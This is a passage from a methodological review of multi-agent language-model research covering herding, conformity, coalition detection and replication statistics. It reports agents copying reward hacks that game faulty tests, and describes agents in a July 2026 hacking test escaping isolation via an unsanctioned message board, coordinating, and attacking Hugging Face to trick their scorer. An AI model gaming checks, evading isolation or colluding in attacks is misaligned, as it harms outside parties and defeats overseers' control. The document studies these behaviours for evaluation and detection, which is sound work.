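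The gain was 0.43 for DeepSeek's model, 0.28 for Qwen, 0.25 for Gemini, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude, with 95% intervals no wider than 0.025. In a control, Yang replaced the neighbour with an impersonal number, and the gain barely changed. It went from 0.47 to 0.50 for DeepSeek and from 0.11 to 0.09 for Claude. The models were therefore responding to the number, not to the fact that it came from another agent. For both models, the gain from a neighbour differed by 0.04 between the main experiment and the control. This is more than the intervals can account for, so they evidently leave out some of the variation between set-ups.

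A gain measured with one neighbour does not predict whether a group will converge. When Yang had six agents discuss an issue in ordinary language, the groups of Claude and GPT-5.5 agents, the two models with the lowest gains, converged to average spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points. The DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups, which included the model with the highest gain, stayed divided, with spreads of 59 to 76 points.

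Measuring each agent's response to a written discussion among several neighbours worked better. The more strongly a model responded to the discussion, the smaller the final spread usually was, with a correlation of −0.70 across 16 models. A test of how easily an agent goes along with a group should therefore use a group, and the same kind of messages as in deployment.

### Does consensus depend on where the agents started?

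Agents can also agree without persuading one another. If every copy of a model, when asked alone, answers that water covers about 71% of the Earth's surface, a group of copies may give that answer whatever its members say.

Yang tests for this by starting the same group from different opinions and comparing the average opinion at the start with the average at the end. The model behind the test is

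final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ × p

where p is the model's own prior opinion and κ is the weight on it. If the agents simply average their opinions, κ is 0 and a group that starts ten points higher also ends ten points higher. If the prior decides everything, κ is 1 and the starting point makes no difference.

On the question about water, Qwen groups ended near 71 whether they started at 15 or at 90, so the slope was 0. DeepSeek and Gemini groups had a slope of 1.01 and ended about where they began. Claude's slope was 0.07 and GPT-5.5's was 0.10. On debatable questions such as remote work and nuclear power, all four models that Yang tested stayed close to their starting average. Researchers who start their agents from only one set of opinions could see the same consensus whether the group moved to a fixed answer or kept its starting average, without knowing which had happened.

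A slope near 1 is a sign of mutual influence only if the opinions also move closer together. If no agent ever changes its mind, the average also stays the same and the slope is 1. Influence does not necessarily improve accuracy. A group that starts with an average of 15 and converges on 15 has reached consensus on a wrong answer, while the Qwen agents reached the right one because their prior outweighed what the others said.

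### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests influence on behaviour rather than opinions in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Vaid recorded the design, sample size and predictions before running each experiment. The agents wrote code for problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test.

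When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file with their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw cheating code marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison is observational, because live teammates determined what each agent saw. A tempting problem would give a team both more cheats to see and more agents willing to cheat. In most of the later experiments, Vaid wrote the file in advance and changed one thing at a time. Each condition used new sessions of the same model, usually on the same 14 problems with six attempts at each. This serves the same purpose as randomisation, because the sessions have no differing histories that could bias the comparison.

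| Comparison | Share that cheated | What put agents in each group |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the file, or none | 96% and 44% | The experimenter |
| Accepted cheat, or the same cheat with its acceptance reversed by an audit | 96% and 68% | The experimenter |
| Accepted cheat by a teammate, or the same code shown as the agent's own earlier attempt | 100% and 86% | The experimenter |
| Unlabelled cheat without a warning in the chat, or with one | 64% and 21% | The experimenter |
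| New problem after seeing an accepted cheat, or after an empty file | 70% and 32% | The experimenter |
| Network of 256 with silent honest agents, or with honest agents that post warnings | 30% and 12% | The experimenter |
| At least one cheating neighbour in the network, or none | 44% and 2% | The agents' own earlier behaviour |

The first row is strong evidence that seeing a cheat caused more cheating. The 44% in the comparison group is high because the instructions for teams said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated even when they worked alone, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team file and were not given the sentence.

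In the third row, agents copied the cheat 86% of the time when they thought it was their own earlier work, which suggests that much of the influence wasn't social. A working solution marked as approved was nearly enough by itself to get agents to copy it. Vaid suggests both that acceptance gives agents permission to cheat and that the code shows them how. Rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the method. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then read the file still cheated.

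Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 attempts and reported the faulty test every time.

The comparison of 44% with 2% comes from 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds.

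Copying probably explains part of the gap between 44% and 2%, but agents weren't assigned cheating neighbours. Only six of the 255 other agents in a network (about 2%) were neighbours of the planted cheater, so most of the 11% that cheated in the first round after the planted cheat had probably not seen it. Vaid found another cause in a separate experiment, in which 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test. Neighbouring agents that see the same failures may all start cheating without copying each other.

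Whether agents cheat also depends on the problem. On a second problem, a planted agent cheated in every round, but the other agents never did in 3,055 submissions. Pooling the two problems would therefore make an agent's cheating correlate with its neighbours' even if no agent copied another. For a cleaner comparison, a researcher could run each network twice, once with the planted cheater and once with an honest agent in its place, and compare what that agent's six neighbours do in the next round.

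### Popularity in parallel worlds

Agents can also influence each other through a shared count, without addressing one another. In the 2006 Music Lab experiment, the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people download unknown songs in several separate online "worlds", some of which showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 168,480 agents from 13 language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*.

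The agents had different ages, countries and musical tastes. One after another, they looked at the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The experiment used 17 worlds for each model. In one, 1,440 agents saw no information about earlier choices. The other 16 had 720 agents each, who saw how many recommendations every song had received. Eight of these worlds listed the songs in random order, and the other eight listed the most recommended songs first.

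The mean Gini coefficient of the songs' popularity was 0.446 without counts, 0.706 with counts and 0.794 with counts and ranking. The researchers decided which worlds showed counts and kept the songs and the model the same throughout, so the first increase is an effect of seeing the counts. The second increase is less certain because it was not statistically significant across models. It could also partly reflect a preference for titles near the top of a list, although most models showed little sign of this preference when the order was random.

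Agents can agree without influencing one another. The agents' Gini coefficient started at 0.446, compared with 0.187 for people choosing independently in the original experiment. Copies of one model share tastes, even when assigned different personalities, and an observer who saw only the final counts could mistake this agreement for herding.

Parallel worlds can help separate influence from shared taste. Shared taste should produce the same winners in every world, whereas influence lets different songs win by chance. Hashemi and colleagues measured how much each song's share of recommendations differed between pairs of worlds. For all 13 models, it differed more in worlds with counts. They also tested whether a song's later popularity was better predicted by its share among the first 30 agents or by its share in the world without counts. When the list was ranked, the first 30 agents were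 the better predictor for every model. For the small model Gemma 3 4B, later popularity had a correlation of 0.998 with the first 30 agents' choices and 0.118 with the world without counts, so later agents almost exactly reproduced whatever the first 30 had happened to choose. For GPT-5, the correlations were 0.889 and 0.815, so shared taste could explain much more of a song's popularity.

Models with higher scores on a capability index generally herded less. People's choices moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 worlds, while the models showed no consistent correction. However, the human participants listened to different songs and decided whether to download them, so the comparison is rough.

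The experiment measures how strongly a population responds to its own earlier choices, but not how much any single agent contributed. The first 30 agents were influential because they chose first, and the researchers did not control what they chose. To measure how much a few agents could steer the rest, an evaluator could plant the first 30 recommendations for a randomly chosen song and see how often it wins.

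## How can coalitions among agents be detected?

The members of a coalition act together, so influence alone does not make one. When one agent copies another's cheating, for example, both may still be working only for themselves. Researchers have no single score for acting together. Network scientists look for groups with many links among their members, ethologists record which animals help each other in fights, and game theorists calculate which groups could decide an outcome by voting together.

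### Densely linked groups

Community detection divides a network into groups that have many links inside them and few between them. The usual score for such a division is modularity, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004:

Q = Σ [L/M − (K/2M)²]

The sum runs over the groups. M is the number of links in the whole network, L is the number inside a group, and K is the sum of its members' degrees. L/M is the share of links inside the group, and (K/2M)² is roughly the share that would be there if every agent kept its number of links but its partners were chosen at random.

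Suppose agents A, B and C form a triangle, D, E and F form another, and one link joins C to D. Each triangle contains three of the seven links, and its members' degrees add up to 7. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or 0.179, to Q, so Q is 0.357. Treating all six agents as one group gives a Q of 0.

A network can have a high Q without having groups. A ring of 20 agents, each linked only to its two neighbours, has no natural boundaries, but cutting it into four arcs of five gives a Q of 0.55, and so does cutting it into five arcs of four. Algorithms search for the division with the highest Q, so they will usually find one that scores well. A fairer test runs the same search on randomised networks in which each agent keeps the same number of links, and compares the resulting scores with the original.

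Agents that form a clear group in a network may have no joint purpose. Software may have put them in the same channel, or they may be arguing, since message counts don't distinguish allies from opponents. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes simple agents that amplified one another's posts without human direction. A network of reposts could look much the same if each agent had separate instructions to promote the same story. The case for a coalition is stronger if the groups predict something that wasn't used to build the network, such as how the agents vote.

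### Support in conflicts

Ethologists usually call it a coalition when one animal joins another against a third. In the 1970s the primatologist Frans de Waal watched the chimpanzee Nikkie rise above Luit at Arnhem Zoo with the support of Yeroen, an older male that Luit had deposed. An interaction matrix can't represent this, because each cell covers only two individuals. The researcher has to record who supported whom against whom, and who was present but stayed out.

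Suppose agent C joins 12 disputes between A and B and takes A's side in 10 of them. If C chose sides by tossing a coin, the chance of it siding with A at least 10 times would be about 2%. But C may back whoever is winning, so the researcher should also check what C does when A is losing.

Language-model agents often take sides by endorsing proposals. If agent C endorses A's proposal over B's in 10 of 12 disputes, it may do so because it would have written the same proposals itself, rather than because it is allied with A. One check is to show both proposals from each dispute, without names, to a fresh copy of C that has no memory of A or B. If the copy also prefers A's proposal in 10 of the 12 disputes, C's record is no evidence of an alliance.

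### The power to decide an outcome

Agents can decide an outcome together even if they rarely talk. Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The Banzhaf index counts how often each agent is critical, meaning that a winning group would lose without it.

| Winning group | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

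A is critical three times and B and C once each, so their shares of power are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. B has 49 times as many votes as C but no more power, because A can pass a proposal with either of them. If the quota rises to 52, C's vote never matters, and A and B each have half the power.

If agents join a group one at a time, an agent's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which its votes bring the total up to the quota. With a quota of 51, A does so in four of the six orders and B and C in one each, so their indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. These differ from the Banzhaf results because the Banzhaf index weights every group equally, while Shapley–Shubik weights every order equally.

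Both indices describe the voting rules, not what the agents do. If B and C always vote together, they form a bloc of 50 votes. Neither A nor the bloc can then win without the other, so each has half of the power. This raises the combined Banzhaf share of B and C from 2/5 to 1/2, but the researcher must already know about the bloc to calculate the new share.

Most populations of agents don't hold formal votes, but an evaluator can still rerun a task with some agents switched off to see which groups can bring about an outcome. Twenty agents can form more than a million groups, so in practice the evaluator would test a random sample of them.

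### Which groups would last?

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies which groups language-model agents would choose to form. It uses a hedonic game, in which each agent cares only about who is in its own group. A division of the agents into groups is Nash-stable if no agent would rather join another group or be alone.

In this version, each agent has a score for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A group's value is the average of the highest scores among its members on each skill, minus a coordination penalty of 0.15 × k^1.3, where k is the number of members. The members share the value equally.

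The paper's first theorem guarantees that, under certain conditions, a stable division into groups exists and agents moving one at a time will reach one. The main condition is that any move that benefits the mover also raises the total value of all the groups. The total can't rise forever, so the moves must stop. The agents also have to judge values accurately enough. In the experiments, this meant an error below 0.04, but the models' estimated errors were between 0.14 and 0.22, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

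A second theorem gives a minimum probability of stability for agents that make such errors. This minimum depends mainly on how consistently an agent gives the same answer to the same question. For their best prompt, Guo and colleagues calculate a minimum of 35%, but they use a success rate of 0.90 taken from the experiments. If they used the theorem's own lower limit for that rate, 0.38, the minimum would be about 14%.

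The experiments used six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. Each of six methods was tested in 400 episodes, and an episode counted as unstable if agents were still moving between coalitions after 30 rounds. A prompt that led the agents through skills, coordination costs and each member's share produced stable divisions in 73.2% of episodes. The rate was 58.4% with general step-by-step reasoning, 41.8% with a direct question and 28.3% with random assignment.

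These percentages are hard to interpret, because by the published formula every agent would do best alone. One GPT-4 agent has skill scores of 0.68, 0.73 and 0.76, so it is worth 0.57 by itself. Even a pair with the highest score on every skill would be worth only 0.39, or about 0.20 per member, and larger groups would do worse. The only stable division therefore leaves every agent on its own. Yet in an episode that the paper presents as a success, a lone agent joins a pair. The final check relied on the agents' answers about whether they wanted to move, not on the formula, so 73.2% is the share of episodes in which the agents said they would stay.

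The model also assumes that agents report their preferences truthfully and belong to one group at a time, but colluding agents might do neither. A stability test shows whether a known grouping would last, so it is little help to an evaluator who doesn't yet know whether any agents are working together.

### Agreement without coordination

Copies of one model often make the same choice without any contact, which is the main source of false positives in a search for coalitions. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) shows how this happens with a naming game, which repeatedly paired agents at random from populations of 24 copies of a model. Each agent in a pair picked a letter, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their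 last five rounds, and the prompt never mentioned a wider population.

Whole populations choosing from ten letters settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds. When agents could choose from the full alphabet, they always settled on A. But agents overwhelmingly chose A in their first round, when they had no memory of earlier rounds, so their agreement may not be the result of coordination.

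A first-round test can miss other shared tendencies. When Llama 3.1 70B could choose only Q or M, it had no significant preference in the first round, but by the third it chose M 56% of the time. The bias came from how it responded to its own history. After playing M and then Q and failing to match either time, it chose M in 85% of cases. An unbiased model would choose Q just as often after playing Q and then M without a match, but Llama did so in only 45% of cases.

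Flint Ashery and colleagues then planted a committed minority, a group of agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to convert the rest of the population ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B (one agent in 48) to 67% for Llama 2 70B. It also depended on the letter, because displacing one that the population was biased towards took a larger minority. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter even without a committed minority, so a researcher who ran no control could credit a planted minority with a change that would have happened anyway.

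Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be repeating what they have read about such games. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified the game as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best move. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models treated the game as one played against a single partner. If every pair had kept its first successful letter, the population would have stayed divided.

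For detecting coalitions, the objection matters less than the models' preferences. An agent that knows the game still has no way to know which of ten equivalent letters to pick, so unbiased agents can agree on one only by interacting. Even then, each agent is trying to match its current partner and doesn't need to aim for agreement across the population.

Agents can also converge without any reward for it. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (2026), gave each agent one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time saw a list of the others' current choices and chose again, with no memory and no instruction to agree. The preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), gives the probability of choosing the first option as

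P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where m is the share of agents that hold the first option minus the share that hold the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly the agents follow the majority. If 30 of 50 agents hold the first option, m is 0.2. An agent then picks that option with a probability of 50% if β is 0, 60% if β is 1 and 77% if β is 3. At a β of 1, the 60% majority just about reproduces itself. Above 1, a small lead tends to grow.

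In most models β fell as groups grew, so each had a size beyond which full agreement became very unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest size tested. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception. The models recognised a three-to-one majority in a list of any length, but had more trouble with narrow majorities in long lists.

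The agents in this experiment influence one another, so similarity alone does not explain their agreement. But the agreement is not evidence of a shared aim, because following the majority is enough to produce it. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show "a basic ingredient" and not an ability to work together on complex tasks. Conformity can still be dangerous, and De Marzo also described later work in which it alone led populations of individually aligned agents to settle into misaligned behaviour.

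### A baseline for copies of one model

A suitable null model removes contact between the agents but keeps everything else they share. The evaluator runs each agent alone with the same model, prompt, task and information, then groups agents from separate runs. Any agreement within these artificial groups comes from the agents' similarity.

This baseline can be high. If a model working alone approves a request 90% of the time, two copies that never communicate will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A pair in the real population that agrees 85% of the time is then only three percentage points above the baseline.

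The evaluator has to compare the copies' answers separately for each question, because pooling the questions can mislead. If every copy approves the same half of the requests, the copies always agree, but their overall approval rate of 50% predicts only 50% agreement by chance.

Agents working alone have no history of interaction, so this null model would miss biases like Llama 3.1's preference for M. A second control gives each agent real messages from a different run of the same experiment. The agents still have a history to respond to, but they can't be carrying out a plan with the agents around them. Any agreement that remains doesn't depend on the particular partners.

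Agreement is also the wrong measure when members of a coalition divide up the work, because they seldom do the same thing. For example, one agent may search while another checks the results. The evaluator should instead test whether each agent's choice of task depends on what the others have taken on, and compare the result with the same baselines.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. Many agents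 had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They wanted to trick the automated scorer, and most seem to have joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased model, so similar behaviour is weak evidence that they were acting together. For example, one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, and about five hours later another did the same, apparently without having seen the first. A third agent copied the idea, and its transcript shows that it inspected an existing mailbox first.

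The better evidence comes from agents that changed their plans in response to others. One agent asked the board for consent before emailing an outside researcher, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it. A coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents also risked or gave up their own chance of success to get information for the rest. METR concludes that the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

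METR did not compute modularity or voting power, but its data could support several of the measures in this section.

| Evidence | Possible measure | Explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| About 24,800 messages to particular agents | Modularity | Agents with the same task had the same questions |
| Agents backing or opposing one another's plans | Support in conflicts | They judged the plans alike |
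| Requests to hold, and vetoes | Power to block an outcome | The plan would have stopped anyway |
| Assignments, and what the recipients did next | Change in behaviour after an assignment | The recipient had already chosen that work |
| Share of active agents in the attack, up from about 20% to over 90% | Excess over copies without contact | Copies reacted alike to the same news |

The vetoes show why an agent's formal right to block a plan and its actual power to do so need to be measured separately. Any agent had the right to block either of two plans. The agent that wanted to send an email waited for an answer and obeyed it, but another agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead.

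The sacrifices are somewhat weaker evidence of a coalition than they look. Many of the sacrificing agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. But an agent working alone would have had no reason to take these risks, since only the others could use what it learned.

The rise in participation is even harder to interpret. METR had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model identified an interest in the scorer as a motive for 97 of them, but a direct assignment or division of labour for only 25. Many may have joined because they had the same problem and read about the same opportunity. METR did not check these classifications in detail, and warns that its AI analysts may have exaggerated how coordinated the agents were.

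Early on 12 July, all eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators happened to stop running, and activity fell sharply. But a large share of the other agents stopped at the same time, so the fall doesn't show that the group depended on its coordinators.

The data also lack a comparison group, because METR's transcripts cover only agents that used the board. OpenAI could compare these agents with copies that had the same tasks and similar budgets but never found the board. If few of those copies tried to attack Hugging Face, the agents' similarity alone would not explain why 700 agents did.

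## Would another run or another model give the same answer?

The attack on Hugging Face happened once, so its logs can't show how much of the agents' organisation would reappear if OpenAI ran the same test again. A single experimental run, however detailed its log, also shows only one of the ways the same set-up could have developed.

### One population is one observation

Agents in a run read and answer one another, so if an early message happens to win over half the group, thousands of later messages may reflect that one accident. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the term pseudoreplication for counting such messages as separate observations. It advises researchers to find the level at which an experiment makes fresh random choices, reduce each unit at that level to one number, and compare those numbers. For interacting agents, that unit is the run, which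 has only one h′ however many contests it contains.

Averages over agents or messages are easier to misuse. Let ρ be the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if two observations from the same run are no more alike than two from different runs, and 1 if they are identical. Then m observations from one run are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, ten messages are worth about five independent ones, a thousand are worth 9.9, and no number of messages is worth more than ten.

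*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) shows that a p-value can depend heavily on whether each agent or each run counts as one observation. Eight copies of a model received private briefings about dividing a budget. In some runs the copies then talked for 30 rounds, and in others they didn't talk. All of them answered a short personality questionnaire before and after, and the answers of the agents that talked changed more. In one of the two budget scenarios, the p-value for this difference was below 10⁻⁷ when comparing agents (64 against 40) and 0.0008 when comparing runs (eight against five). Both are significant. In the other scenario, a weaker difference, between agents that talked and agents that had neither briefings nor conversation, had a p-value of 0.002 by agent but 0.0545 by run, which is not significant at the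 0.05 level.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that interaction makes agents dependent on one another. Their correlations don't show this directly, because ρ was highest (0.13) among agents that had only read the briefings, and in both scenarios it was lower among agents that had talked. These estimates are rough, with only five to eight runs per condition. The better reason to treat the run as the unit of analysis is that agents in the same run could affect one another.

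More runs don't help much if they share their starting conditions. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) reports 468 runs from only three seeds. Each seed fixed the agents' dispositions, opening opinions and networks, so the paper doesn't treat the runs as independent replications.

### The same log, a new seed, a new model

A researcher can check a result by scoring the same log again, repeating the run with a new seed, or changing the model or prompt.

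Scoring the same log again should be the easiest test to pass. Landau's h always gives the same value for the same matrix, but a judge model may label a message differently the second time, and many community-finding algorithms make random choices. Ji and colleagues fixed the seed of their community-finding algorithm, so the same data always produce the same communities. A researcher would have to try other seeds to find out whether the communities depend on the one they chose.

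Rerunning a simulation with a new seed can greatly change the outcome. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) simulated a town where ten agents could work, vote, steal or attack one another. In one condition, five runs with identical rules had 2, 13, 33, 89 and 123 crimes. The town was a rebuilt version of Emergence World, whose developers had run one world for each of four models and one with a mixture of models. Those original worlds ended very differently, but with one run each, nobody can tell how much of the difference was due to the model rather than chance.

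Changing a prompt can alter the results even when its meaning stays the same. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Rewriting the agents' character description from prose into a bullet list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points for GPT-5.2. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a study that used only DeepSeek would have found almost no effect.

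Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, rebuilt the naming game of Flint Ashery and colleagues with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The original prompt asks the model, as an outside observer, to predict a player's choice. With that wording, 7 of 20 populations settled on the letter M, compared with all 20 when the prompt addressed the model as the player. The rebuilt game used a different model and settings, so this result shows that the new version is sensitive to the wording but doesn't show whether the original was.

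Agreement between models can also mislead. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) reports that 22 models all scored exactly 0 on a measure of group interaction when the software matched agents in random pairs. In groups of three or five, the score was 1. The protocol fixed these scores, so the agreement gives no information about how the models behave.

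### The shape of a hierarchy and who is on top

A population may form the same kind of hierarchy in every run but with different agents leading it. For example, most of the 300 Chicken Coop populations formed a strict order, but few formed the same one.

*The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies* (Chase and Lindquist, 2016) describes an experiment that separated groups of four cichlid fish for two weeks, long enough for them to forget one another, and then reunited them. The second hierarchy differed from the first in 73% of the groups. The order was still partly repeatable, because 27% of the groups formed the same hierarchy again, and a random strict order would match the first in only 1 case in 24. When pairs met in isolation, the same fish won both times in 94% of cases, compared with 75% for pairs within groups. One-to-one trials may therefore be a poor guide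 to which agent will lead a group.

A hierarchy's shape can recur even when all the members have changed position. *Rapid changes in plasma corticosterone and medial amygdala transcriptome profiles* describes 52 new groups of male mice, each made up of animals that had previously held the same rank. All 52 groups formed a linear hierarchy within 70 minutes, including those made up entirely of former leaders.

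*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on language-model agents. They ran the same world of 50 agents ten times. The agents had fixed personas and no task, and chose whom to contact. In every run, contact was broad at first, then narrowed to a few lasting pairs. Of 37 measures of the network and the agents' behaviour, 32 met the study's standard for stability.

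Some pairs also recurred across runs. Pairs that lasted in at least five of the ten runs were 2.7 times as common as in a null model that preserved each agent's number of lasting partners. But this pattern held only for the main combination of model and personas, and five runs would have been too few to detect it. Agents running on GLM-4.5-Air or Gemini 3.8 Flash formed denser networks with more lasting partners.

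If the same agent leads in repeated runs, its prompt may be the reason. Across 26 runs of the simulated town, an agent called Anchor committed 90% of the crimes, and its profile included an instruction to create conflict through physical confrontation.

To test whether the same agent keeps leading, a researcher can shuffle names and speaking order between runs and count how often each agent comes first. If ten agents are interchangeable, the chance that any of them leads at least five of ten runs is under 2%. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) reports a similar count of how often each type of agent survived to the end in 20 runs. If the same agent always leads, an evaluator can inspect it before deployment. If the same structure recurs with different leaders, whoever monitors the system has to identify the leader during each run.

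### How many populations are enough?

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new prompt changes h′ by 0.1, and h′ varies between populations with a standard deviation of 0.2. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of populations per condition is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2/0.1)² ≈ 63

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, called power. Because the evaluator must also estimate the standard deviation from the data, the required number rises to 64, or 128 populations in total. Detecting a difference half as large would take about four times as many.

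A standard deviation of 0.2 is plausible for small groups. If coin tosses settled every dyad, the standard deviation would be 0.22 for six agents and 0.11 for ten. At 0.11, about 20 populations per condition would be enough.

Few studies of language-model agents run that many populations, mainly because of the cost. *SocioVerse2* (2026) reports three runs for each language model in one set of tests and single runs for its largest cases. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises reliance on single runs and uses 30. None of the studies below measured h′, but the table shows the smallest difference in h′ that each could have detected with its number of runs if the standard deviation were 0.2.

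| Populations per condition | Smallest difference in h′ detectable with 80% power | Studies with this many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.61 | *SocioVerse2* |
| 5 | 0.40 | Ji and colleagues, most conditions in Hyland-Wood and colleagues |
| 10 | 0.26 | Alisch and colleagues |
| 20 | 0.18 | Downes and colleagues |
| 30 | 0.15 | Ye and colleagues, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* |
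| 64 | 0.10 | – |

With three runs per condition, some tests can't reach significance. There are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so an exact two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.10, as Zheng and colleagues point out.

### Choices that can change the result

The analyst's decisions can shift a score by as much as the effect under study. In the four-agent example at the start, a bare majority of wins was enough for dominance, and h′ was 0.8. If dominance instead requires winning 80% of contests, C's six wins out of eight against D are too few, and their relationship becomes unknown. h′ rises to 0.9, even though the log is the same and fewer relationships are settled.

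The answer also depends on the time window. Chase and Lindquist explain that researchers usually summarise a period with few or no counterattacks, which favours finding orderly hierarchies. When Chase and Lindquist updated the hierarchy of one group of hens after every peck, it switched between linear and non-linear five times on the first day. About half of 14 such groups had a non-linear hierarchy at some point in 12 hours.

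Results also depend on what researchers count as a link, which helps to explain why estimates of returned links on Moltbook differed so widely. The choice of judge model can reverse a finding. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) reports an exploratory test of responses to misinformation in which two models labeled the agents' stances. The judges agreed on only 43.6% of labels, with a kappa of 0.26, and disagreed about the direction of the effect, so the researchers drew no conclusion about which response worked best.

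Three thresholds, three time windows, two definitions of a link and two judges make 36 possible analyses. If there were no real effect and the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 84%. The true chance would be lower because the analyses share data, but an analyst free to choose among them would still have a good chance of getting a significant result.

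Preregistration prevents this by fixing the main analysis before anyone sees the results. Zheng and colleagues did not preregister, so readers can't check that they chose the questionnaire as their main outcome in advance. A preregistered threshold can still be wrong, so researchers can also run every reasonable combination of analysis choices and report all the results, which is called multiverse analysis. A plot of the results in order of size, called a specification curve, shows whether the conclusion depends on only a few of these combinations.

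Downes and colleagues applied this approach to the set-up of the naming game. Besides changing the viewpoint, they tried six other variations, such as listing an agent's memories in a different order. The share of populations that settled on M ranged from 30% to 55%, compared with 35% for their baseline. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the versions may still differ, because distinguishing 35% from 55% with 80% power would take about 95 runs of each.

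Ye and colleagues recommend separating changes that should not matter, such as formatting, from changes to the social situation, such as who is connected to whom. A result that depends on formatting is probably an artefact of the implementation, but if it depends on the network, the claim may still hold for networks of that kind.

### The peer-voted stress tests

The main experiment by Usman and Williamson, from August 2026, was preregistered and used a paired design. Twelve agents wrote short posts about a policy question over six rounds and voted on one another's posts. In the control condition, they saw only the topic. In the second condition, they also saw five of the previous round's posts, with the most liked first. In the third and fourth conditions, one of the five posts came from an attacker pushing one side. A single account posted the attacks in one of these conditions, and four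 accounts making the same argument posted them in the other. The agents saw 60 attacking posts in total in each.

Each block had one run of each of the four conditions, all with the same model, topic and seed, so differences between models or topics could not be mistaken for effects of the conditions. The experiment had 112 blocks, 448 runs and 35,616 posts, and the researchers used the blocks as the unit of analysis. Pairing can also reduce the number of runs needed. In the h′ example, if paired populations had a correlation of 0.5, 34 pairs would be enough instead of 64 populations per condition.

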